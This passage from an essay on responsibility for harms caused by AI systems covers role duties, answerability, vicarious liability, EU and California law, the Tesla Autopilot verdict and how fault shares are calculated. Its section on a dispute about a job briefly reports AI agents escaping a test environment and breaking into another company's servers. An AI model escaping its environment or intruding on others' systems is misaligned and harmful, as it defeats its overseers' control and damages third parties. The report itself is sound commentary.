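When these conditions fail, part of the duty remains. If the nurse notices that a patient with a low score is struggling to breathe, she must act, however unfairly the hospital has treated her, because the patient is relying on her and did not cause the unfairness. But she no longer owes it to the hospital to keep doing the extra work without complaint. If that work later causes her to make a mistake, more of the blame belongs to whoever assigned it to her.

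### Pushing the boundaries of a role

If the people at the top define roles badly, those who hold the roles may have to change them. Zheng (2018) argues in *What is My Role in Changing the System?* that they have a responsibility to do so. Zheng writes about structural injustice, which decent people help to maintain by making ordinary choices under pressure. For example, unprejudiced parents can keep schools racially segregated by looking for the best school for their children.

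Zheng's Role-Ideal Model defines a social role as a set of expectations that apply to people because of their relationships with others, and that everyone involved upholds through rewards and penalties. A role-ideal is a person's own view of how best to meet those expectations. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Expectations never say exactly what to do, so anyone in a role constantly has to decide how to perform it.
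2. Holding a role means being expected to perform it well. A teacher's job is to be a good teacher.
3. Performing it well requires thinking about what the role is for and how it could serve that purpose better.
4. Acting on such thoughts pushes the boundaries of the role and changes what others expect of theirs. When professors sign an open letter, for example, a sympathetic dean has more room to act.
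5. Social structures consist of connected roles, so changing a role changes the structure a little.

On this view, "that's not my job" is no excuse for ignoring a job's wider effects, because thinking about them is part of doing the job well. Zheng separates this responsibility from blame. A colleague can ask a teacher to diversify a syllabus without implying that the teacher did anything wrong before.

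Zheng thus thinks people can find a critical standpoint within their roles, whereas MacIntyre thinks they need one outside them as well. In Zheng's example, a whistleblower at the US National Security Agency might say that she acted on principles the agency had sworn to protect. A critic could object that she acted simply as a moral person. Zheng agrees, but adds that she did so through her role, with the knowledge and powers it gave her. Appealing to an organisation's principles works when it professes decent ones. J's railway gave him none to appeal to, so MacIntyre's outside standpoint is still necessary.

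The model also can't settle whose ideal is right, as Zheng acknowledges. Two sincere engineers may disagree about whether a good engineer releases improvements quickly because patients are waiting or holds them back for another month of tests. Role-ideals can prompt an argument about the written duties, but they can't replace those duties.

Fraser (2020) objects in *Opting-In* that a role can justify extra burdens only for people who chose it. Zheng had partly anticipated this, replying that anyone in a role, even flipping burgers, is open to the expectation of doing it well. That supports an expectation of competence, but it doesn't show that someone pushed into a role owes as much effort to reform it as someone who sought it out, so Fraser has the better argument about burdens. Choice comes in degrees, however. The hospital's executives chose to buy the model, the nurse chose nursing but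 not the model, and the patient chose neither the role of patient nor the model.

Marin (2024), in *Structural Responsibility*, shifts attention from social roles to structural positions. Marin argues that people can change an unjust structure by using the power their position in it gives them, especially by refusing some of its demands while remaining in it. Students who campaigned against sweatshops in the late 1990s had influence partly because the public saw college students as respectable and well informed, which no description of a student's duties would mention. Similarly, a hospital group that provides a tenth of the developer's income can demand better testing, though its legal role as deployer does not include that power.

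Zheng, Fraser and Marin write about structural injustice, and their points apply only partly to AI work. The triage model's drift resembles their subject, and if the patients it put at risk were mostly poor, it would be a structural injustice in the full sense. But changing a whole society takes pressure from many people over many years, whereas a hospital board and a developer could rewrite the roles around one model next month. The board and developer should therefore bear the main responsibility, not a nurse who tries to stretch the limits of her role.

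Pushing boundaries can also be dangerous around a safety system. An engineer who quietly lowers an alarm threshold because she thinks it is better for patients may disable a check that someone else relies on. In this kind of work, people should stretch their roles by asking questions, reporting, proposing changes and refusing openly, not by taking over another person's task without telling them. Marin's point about levers is the easiest to apply. Whoever draws up the list can record who has the power to make another party change, and expect more of those who have it.

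### A dispute about what the job was

People who openly stretch their role can still lose their jobs if they and their employer disagree about where it ends. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

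In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The company later called this a violation of "clear policies" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not go into detail, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

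Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that they kept to the working norms of the time, and that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR in the investigation. According to ABC News, he said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with them. The letter also says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

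Both sides could be partly right. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, but he could still have shared something, or used a channel, that the rules forbade. Outsiders can't decide whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what he shared and what the rules said about it. If OpenAI had a written rule that staff knew and managers enforced, the researchers' appeal to normal practice is weak. If managers had watched people ignore the rule for months, the practice had become part of the role, and the fair response was to announce a change before punishing anyone.

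OpenAI wrote the role, interpreted it and decided that its holder had overstepped it, although the role was meant to help an outsider examine OpenAI. Better wording would not solve this problem. The holder of such a post needs written limits on what to share, and someone independent of the managers under examination should decide whether the holder has broken them. Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, since an evaluator doesn't need every trade secret, but an independent person can protect it too.

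The researchers say they fear the handling of their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, some staff may start to interpret their roles as narrowly as possible. An engineer who says "that's not my job" may be conscientious but have seen colleagues dismissed after they treated such problems as theirs.

### Signs of an excuse or an unfair role

An organisation can look for signs that people are using their roles as an excuse:

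- Someone can describe a harm and say whose job it is to deal with it, but has never told that person.
- Each party points to the next one along, and the last is a customer who knows less than any of them.
- Managers tell people to stop asking about something, and the people affected gain nothing from the silence.
- People object to a project only by working slowly or badly, because they have nowhere to object openly.

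Other signs suggest that the assignment itself is unfair:

- The people who wrote the roles hold none of the risky or tedious ones.
- A duty arrived after the holder took the job, with no extra time, pay or protection.
- The only way to refuse the duty is to resign.
- Holders learn where their role ends only when someone punishes them for going beyond it.
- The organisation that a role is meant to check can remove its holder without anyone else's agreement.

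The hospital should put these questions to the nurses and engineers as well as their managers, and let them answer anonymously. A manager may believe that anyone could turn down the extra rankings, while every nurse on the ward knows that the last person who tried suffered for it.

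## Blame, explanation and compensation after harm

Suppose everyone involved with the triage model had done their duty, and the woman's death resulted from one of the misses that the hospital had good reason to accept. Nobody would then be to blame, and a role-based theory seems to offer her family no answer when they want to know who is responsible.

Defenders of the theory should accept that it leaves nobody to blame. Nobody did wrong, and a theory that implied otherwise would be worse. But the family may also want an explanation, an apology, money to replace the woman's income, or a promise that the hospital will review the model, and people can owe them these things without having done wrong.

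### The collision at sea

Porter and colleagues use their invented accident with a crewless ship to separate blame from legal liability. The operator on shore saw the danger but lost contact with the ship before changing its course, and the ship's system failed to recognise the other vessel through salt-caked cameras. The other vessel's crew expected the ship to follow the international collision rules. By the time they realised it wouldn't, they couldn't get out of the way.

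The model of the case has two levels of moral responsibility. An outcome is *attributable* to people who meet the usual conditions of causation, control and knowledge, so others can reasonably ask them for their reasons. They are *accountable*, and deserve resentment or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care anyone should show.

| Party | What it did or failed to do | Moral responsibility | Legal position |
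|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on shore | Sent no signal to change course | None for the missing signal, but possibly some for not warning the other crew | Liable only for breaching a duty |
| Ship's owner | Let salt build up on the cameras | Probably accountable, since the risk was foreseeable | Faces possible claims and prosecution |
| Ship's manufacturer | Judged the collision-avoidance system safe to install | Depends on whether it could have foreseen how serious the system's limits were | Loses a product liability claim over the deaths |

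In this version of the story, the manufacturer pays, although the owner may be more to blame. Porter and colleagues expect that a claimant might pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure back to a person could be extremely complicated. Under British shipping regulations, the owner could also be guilty of an offence without intent or knowledge, unless it took all reasonable precautions.

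This case is easier than the hospital's because somebody neglected the dirty cameras. Suppose the owner had cleaned them that morning, but a wave hid the other vessel at an angle that the system had never learned to recognise. If everyone else had also done their duty, the seafarers would still have died, but nobody would be to blame. A court might still make the manufacturer pay, but it is less clear whether anyone would owe the families more than money.

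### Answering without being at fault

Kiener thinks that many people would. On this view, a person is *strictly answerable* for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. They must then explain and justify their conduct to those they harmed, even if they did nothing wrong. The main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The argument for holding him answerable has four steps:

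1. A reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, now have reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow.
2. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. He took every reasonable precaution, but what the precautions were meant to prevent still happened.
3. If he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect to the child's parents and hurt them further.
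4. He can avoid this by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care. Answering is therefore part of the next best thing.

The second step is the weakest. The parents in the first step didn't do what they had reason to do, whereas the driver did everything his obligation required. If his obligation was only to take care, he has nothing to make up for. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his. But the third step is convincing even without the second, because a driver who refused to speak to the parents would wrong them, however carefully he had driven.

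Role-based duties around a learning system mostly concern risk, so people can perform them perfectly and still contribute to a death. An organisation should therefore give one role a separate duty to answer when the risk turns into harm. The family of the person who died then has a claim on whoever holds that role, even if nobody breached a duty before the death.

Many people may be answerable when AI causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and both Carol and Dan have to answer for it. Adding designers, testers and regulators doesn't reduce Carol's or Dan's responsibility, because responsibility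 isn't divided among the people who bear it. Someone who built a faulty backup system that never came into operation has nothing to answer for, because that system didn't cause the crash.

This abundance creates a dilemma, as Kiener recognises, because nobody can question everyone who contributed, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Assigning the duty to explain to a role can resolve this. If the hospital decides in advance that its medical director will speak to families, it isn't choosing a scapegoat, because nobody yet knows whose conduct will need explaining. The developer and the integrator can promise by contract to give the director their part of the account. England's health service already works partly in this way. Its duty of candour requires organisations to tell patients or their families about serious safety incidents and to apologise, whether or not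 anyone was at fault.

The arrangement is fair if people's answers aren't used against them. A director who fears that an insurer will treat every apology as a confession will say as little as possible. The nurse is answerable too, because she contributed to the death and had a duty to guard against it. She could answer briefly, perhaps by saying that she followed the score, saw no sign that it was wrong and is sorry. The hospital shouldn't make her explain how the model works.

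### Volunteering for responsibility

David Enoch and Kiener have both argued that people can also make themselves responsible by saying so. This power resembles promising. Someone who promises to help a friend move house takes on an obligation they did not have before. Similarly, an engineer who told the woman's family "I will answer for this" would then owe them an account.

Victims have an interest in being owed an answer, since someone who merely chooses to answer treats the harm more like a natural misfortune. Only people who took part in making or using the system can meaningfully take responsibility for the harm. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the model's score would insult the family or distract them from the people who knew something.

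Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can now reply that the volunteers were already answerable. By stepping forward, they give others permission to question them first, so singling them out is no longer unfair. This makes the proposal more plausible but less ambitious, because it mostly determines who speaks. Volunteering is also a poor substitute for an existing duty because it depends on goodwill, and the hospital's lawyers may advise everyone to keep quiet.

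Champagne and Tonkens go further and propose that, as a condition of the job, a commander of sufficient rank should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. This would assign responsibility purely by role and guarantee that someone was responsible.

Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a commander sign to accept responsibility does not work for blame. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she signed anything, and a signature doesn't make blame fitting if she was not at fault. Punishing her without fault would be particularly unfair for something as serious as killing civilians. Letting her accept or refuse responsibility for each mission would make the arrangement less unfair, but if she refused, the gap that Champagne and Tonkens wanted to close would return.

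The proposal works better if the commander accepts only a duty to answer. Someone who becomes the hospital's safety manager can fairly agree to explain any deaths connected with the model if the hospital gives her access to its records and to the developer. She could also agree to arrange compensation from the hospital's funds. But if her contract made her personally to blame, the hospital would be choosing a scapegoat before any harm had occurred.

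### Parents, dogs and employers

Children and animals also do harm that nobody else intended, and people have long-standing customs for dealing with it. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it and may have raised the child well, but people would still expect them to apologise, check for burns and help clean up. Parents who only told the child off, as a stranger might, would be misunderstanding what being a parent involves.

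Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for what somebody or something else did. Goetze bases it on "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and the other's begins. Computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goal and decide when training is finished. The system's behaviour therefore reflects some of their intentions, even when they couldn't have predicted it. They should apologise, explain, offer compensation where possible and correct the system, although they may not be to blame. They can also take some credit when the system does good, as a dog's owner can when the dog rescues a stranger.

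The account gives the professionals real responsibility, since they must do something themselves and can't just leave it to an insurer. A weakness is that Goetze makes the duty stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. A conscientious engineer who had put years into the triage model would then owe the family more than a colleague who made the same decisions but cared only about the salary. It would be fairer to base the duty on how much each engineer shaped the model and how much each can still do to correct it. One engineer also can't pay the compensation for a death, so the developer should pay it.

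In a legal version of the same idea, courts in many countries make an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) explains why it is tempting to compare algorithms to employees. A victim whose house is destroyed by a typhoon bears the loss, but a person who destroys a house may have to pay for it. An algorithm is not a person, but people can train it and switch it off, unlike a typhoon.

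The proposals differ on who should be treated as the employer. *Vicarious liability* (2022) would make manufacturers pay for harm from design defects. It offers a narrow version that fits easily into existing law and a broader one that would require reform. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) considers the liability of a business that uses AI for work that only humans could do before. For the triage model, the developer would pay under the first approach and the hospital under the second.

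A more basic obstacle in existing law is that an employer is liable for an employee's civil wrong, but a program can't commit one because it has no legal duties. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent, but this test works badly for mistakes that no human would make. Suppose the model gave a patient a low score because a clerk had typed her date of birth in an unusual format. A nurse who gave a low score for that reason would be extremely careless, yet the model might still miss fewer emergencies than any nurse.

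Vacek and Pascucci (2022) emphasise in *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* that the party who has to pay should have entered voluntarily into the relation with whoever caused the harm. The hospital and the developer both did, but the nurse did not choose to work with the model, so she should not have to pay. This is a fair way of finding a payer, but the family may be compensated without learning anything about why the woman waited.

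### Should every gap be closed?

John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. Many moral choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients can make a defensible choice and still be troubled by it for years. People cope by pretending that the choice wasn't tragic, by carrying the burden themselves or by passing the choice to somebody else. Danaher argues that passing it to a machine can spare everyone the burden, but only if people accept that nobody is then responsible in the usual way.

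The relief would be real for a triage nurse who has to leave someone waiting every evening. But somebody else still made the tragic choice when they decided how cautious the model should be, and so how many missed emergencies to accept in return for shorter queues. That person chose for thousands of patients at once, from an office, and may have felt very little. Danaher's argument is a good reason not to blame the nurse or make her feel guilty, but it doesn't justify leaving the family without an explanation of why the hospital set the model as it did.

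Dane Leigh Gogoshin questions the assumption, made by Matthias and many later writers, that learning machines threaten a valuable practice of holding people morally responsible. Gogoshin asks what good that practice does and argues that AI doesn't threaten what people ought to care about.

On Goetze's account, besides satisfying anger, blame tells wrongdoers that they ignored a moral reason and pushes them to do better. When nobody ignored a moral reason, blame can do neither, so nothing useful is missing without it. Kiener challenges people who still think there is a gap to explain what blame would add once a fair system of answering for harm was in place.

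Blame is useful when someone did ignore a reason. If the inquiry found that a manager had read a warning about drift and deleted it, an explanation alone would not be enough. Kiener allows for blame when an investigation reveals a fault. But people who expect the inquiry to end in blame have a motive to hide what they know, so the hospital should first ask what happened and decide later whether anybody deserves blame.

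### Products that keep learning

The law can make someone pay compensation without settling these arguments. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products first sold in the EU from 9 December 2026, while those already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added products first sold on 9 December itself, which the original wording had left out.

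A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Under one of the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, manufacturers who design products that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Choosing to sell an unpredictable product is therefore a reason to make the manufacturer pay, whereas Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason why nobody could justly be held responsible.

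The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a developer can't argue that its own staff hadn't read the research. The relevant time also includes any period when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by supplying updates. The triage model's developer probably couldn't use this defence, because people who work with such models know that they drift. The defence matters more for kinds of harm that nobody had imagined. EU countries can remove the defence, but any new exception to it must concern particular kinds of product and serve the public interest.

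Manufacturers can also escape liability for a defect that probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software under their control or from a missing safety update. The developer and the hospital could therefore dispute who is liable. If the developer could still adjust or stop the learning, it would struggle to argue that the model had left its control. A hospital that substantially modified the model on its own would count as a manufacturer and might have to pay. A substantial change through continued learning also counts as putting the model on the market again, so a model bought in 2025 might come under the new rules if learning later changed it substantially.

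The family would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. This is difficult if they can't examine the model, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules help the family get some explanation as well as compensation, but only if they sue.

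California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A claimant still needs a ground for liability, such as negligence. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct didn't cause the harm, or that somebody else was more at fault.

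Under AB 316, a developer in California can't deny responsibility on the ground that the model changed itself, but it can argue that it tested for every known kind of change and that this was not one of them. The distinction is narrow but useful, because the permitted argument requires evidence about how the developer did its job, which is what a role-based theory would examine. Since a careful developer may owe nothing, AB 316 leaves some victims without compensation that the EU's rules would provide.

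### One third to Tesla

A lawsuit against Tesla shows how a court divides responsibility when both a driver and a manufacturer contribute to a death. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

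Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla still had a duty to design for inattentive drivers, even though McGee had a duty to watch the road. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make inattention possible. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the safety driver faced charges.

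Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums cover only Tesla's 33% share, so the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage others. More than four fifths of what Tesla has to pay therefore came from the jury's judgement of its conduct and not directly from its 33% share.

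Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require manufacturers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. This is a dispute about the manufacturer's role. If manufacturers only have to match one another, the whole industry can be careless, so it is better to ask which features were available and how much risk they would have removed.

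Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would lower the award only if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million. Three times the full loss would be $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

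The percentages of fault can also decide how much of the loss a victim has to bear. In Florida, each party normally owes only its own share. McGee's two thirds came to about $86 million, which hardly any private driver could pay, and he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Without the punitive damages, the plaintiffs might never have received most of their compensation. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer liable for a defective product owes the victim the full amount even if someone else contributed to the harm, and can then try to recover part of the money from that party. This is fairer to victims, since they didn't choose the driver or the car, but a company that was one third at fault may end up paying all of the compensation.

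The verdict is weak evidence about how courts will treat learning systems. Tesla's drivers were supposed to supervise Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' case concerned its design and how Tesla promoted it, not unexpected behavior the car had learned. A jury might find it much harder to assign a percentage of fault to a developer whose model had changed after months of use in a hospital.

### Can a log calculate the shares?

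Proposals in 2026 would replace such estimates with calculations from records of what an AI agent did. A good log could improve on a jury's impression by showing which instruction the agent received, which tool supplied the wrong data and when a person could have intervened. But people still have to choose how to turn these facts into percentages.

In an invented month, the hospital's model scores 30 emergencies per 10,000 patients too low instead of the usual 10, and the nurses fail to catch 20% of them instead of 10%. Missed emergencies rise from 1 to 6. With only the model's fault there would have been 3, and with only the nurses' fault there would have been 2. The extra 5 can be divided in several ways:

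| Method | Due to the model | Due to the nurses | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count what each fault would have added alone | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Count what correcting each fault would have prevented | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Average the two figures for each fault | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The first method leaves two of the five missed emergencies unexplained, and the second counts two of them twice. Only the third method's figures add up to five. With two contributors, it matches the Shapley value, a standard game theory method for dividing a joint result. That makes it convenient for sharing costs, but doesn't prove that the model is 60% responsible. If compensation came to $1 million, the choice of method would change the developer's share by almost $100,000.

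Philosophers also disagree about how to measure each person's causal contribution to a harm. Kiener discusses two pairs of assassins. In the first pair, each fires a bullet that would have killed the victim on its own, while in the second, it takes both bullets to kill. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin in the first pair contributes more. If it means making a difference to what happens, each assassin in the second pair contributes more, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. A detailed log of the shots would not settle which account is right.

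The calculation also depends on what counts as normal. It uses a 10% failure rate among the nurses as its baseline, though the hospital might have reached 5% with more staff. If the nurses missed more because managers had cut a post, part of the nurses' 40% share belongs to the managers, who don't appear in the agent's log. And the shares would add up to 100% even if everyone had taken proper care, so they don't show whether anyone was at fault.

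Calculated shares are best used only to settle accounts among the companies. The hospital's insurer could pay the family promptly, then use the log to claim part of the money back from the developer's insurer. The two insurers would still need to agree on a method, preferably in the contract, before anyone was hurt, but the family wouldn't have to wait while they argued.
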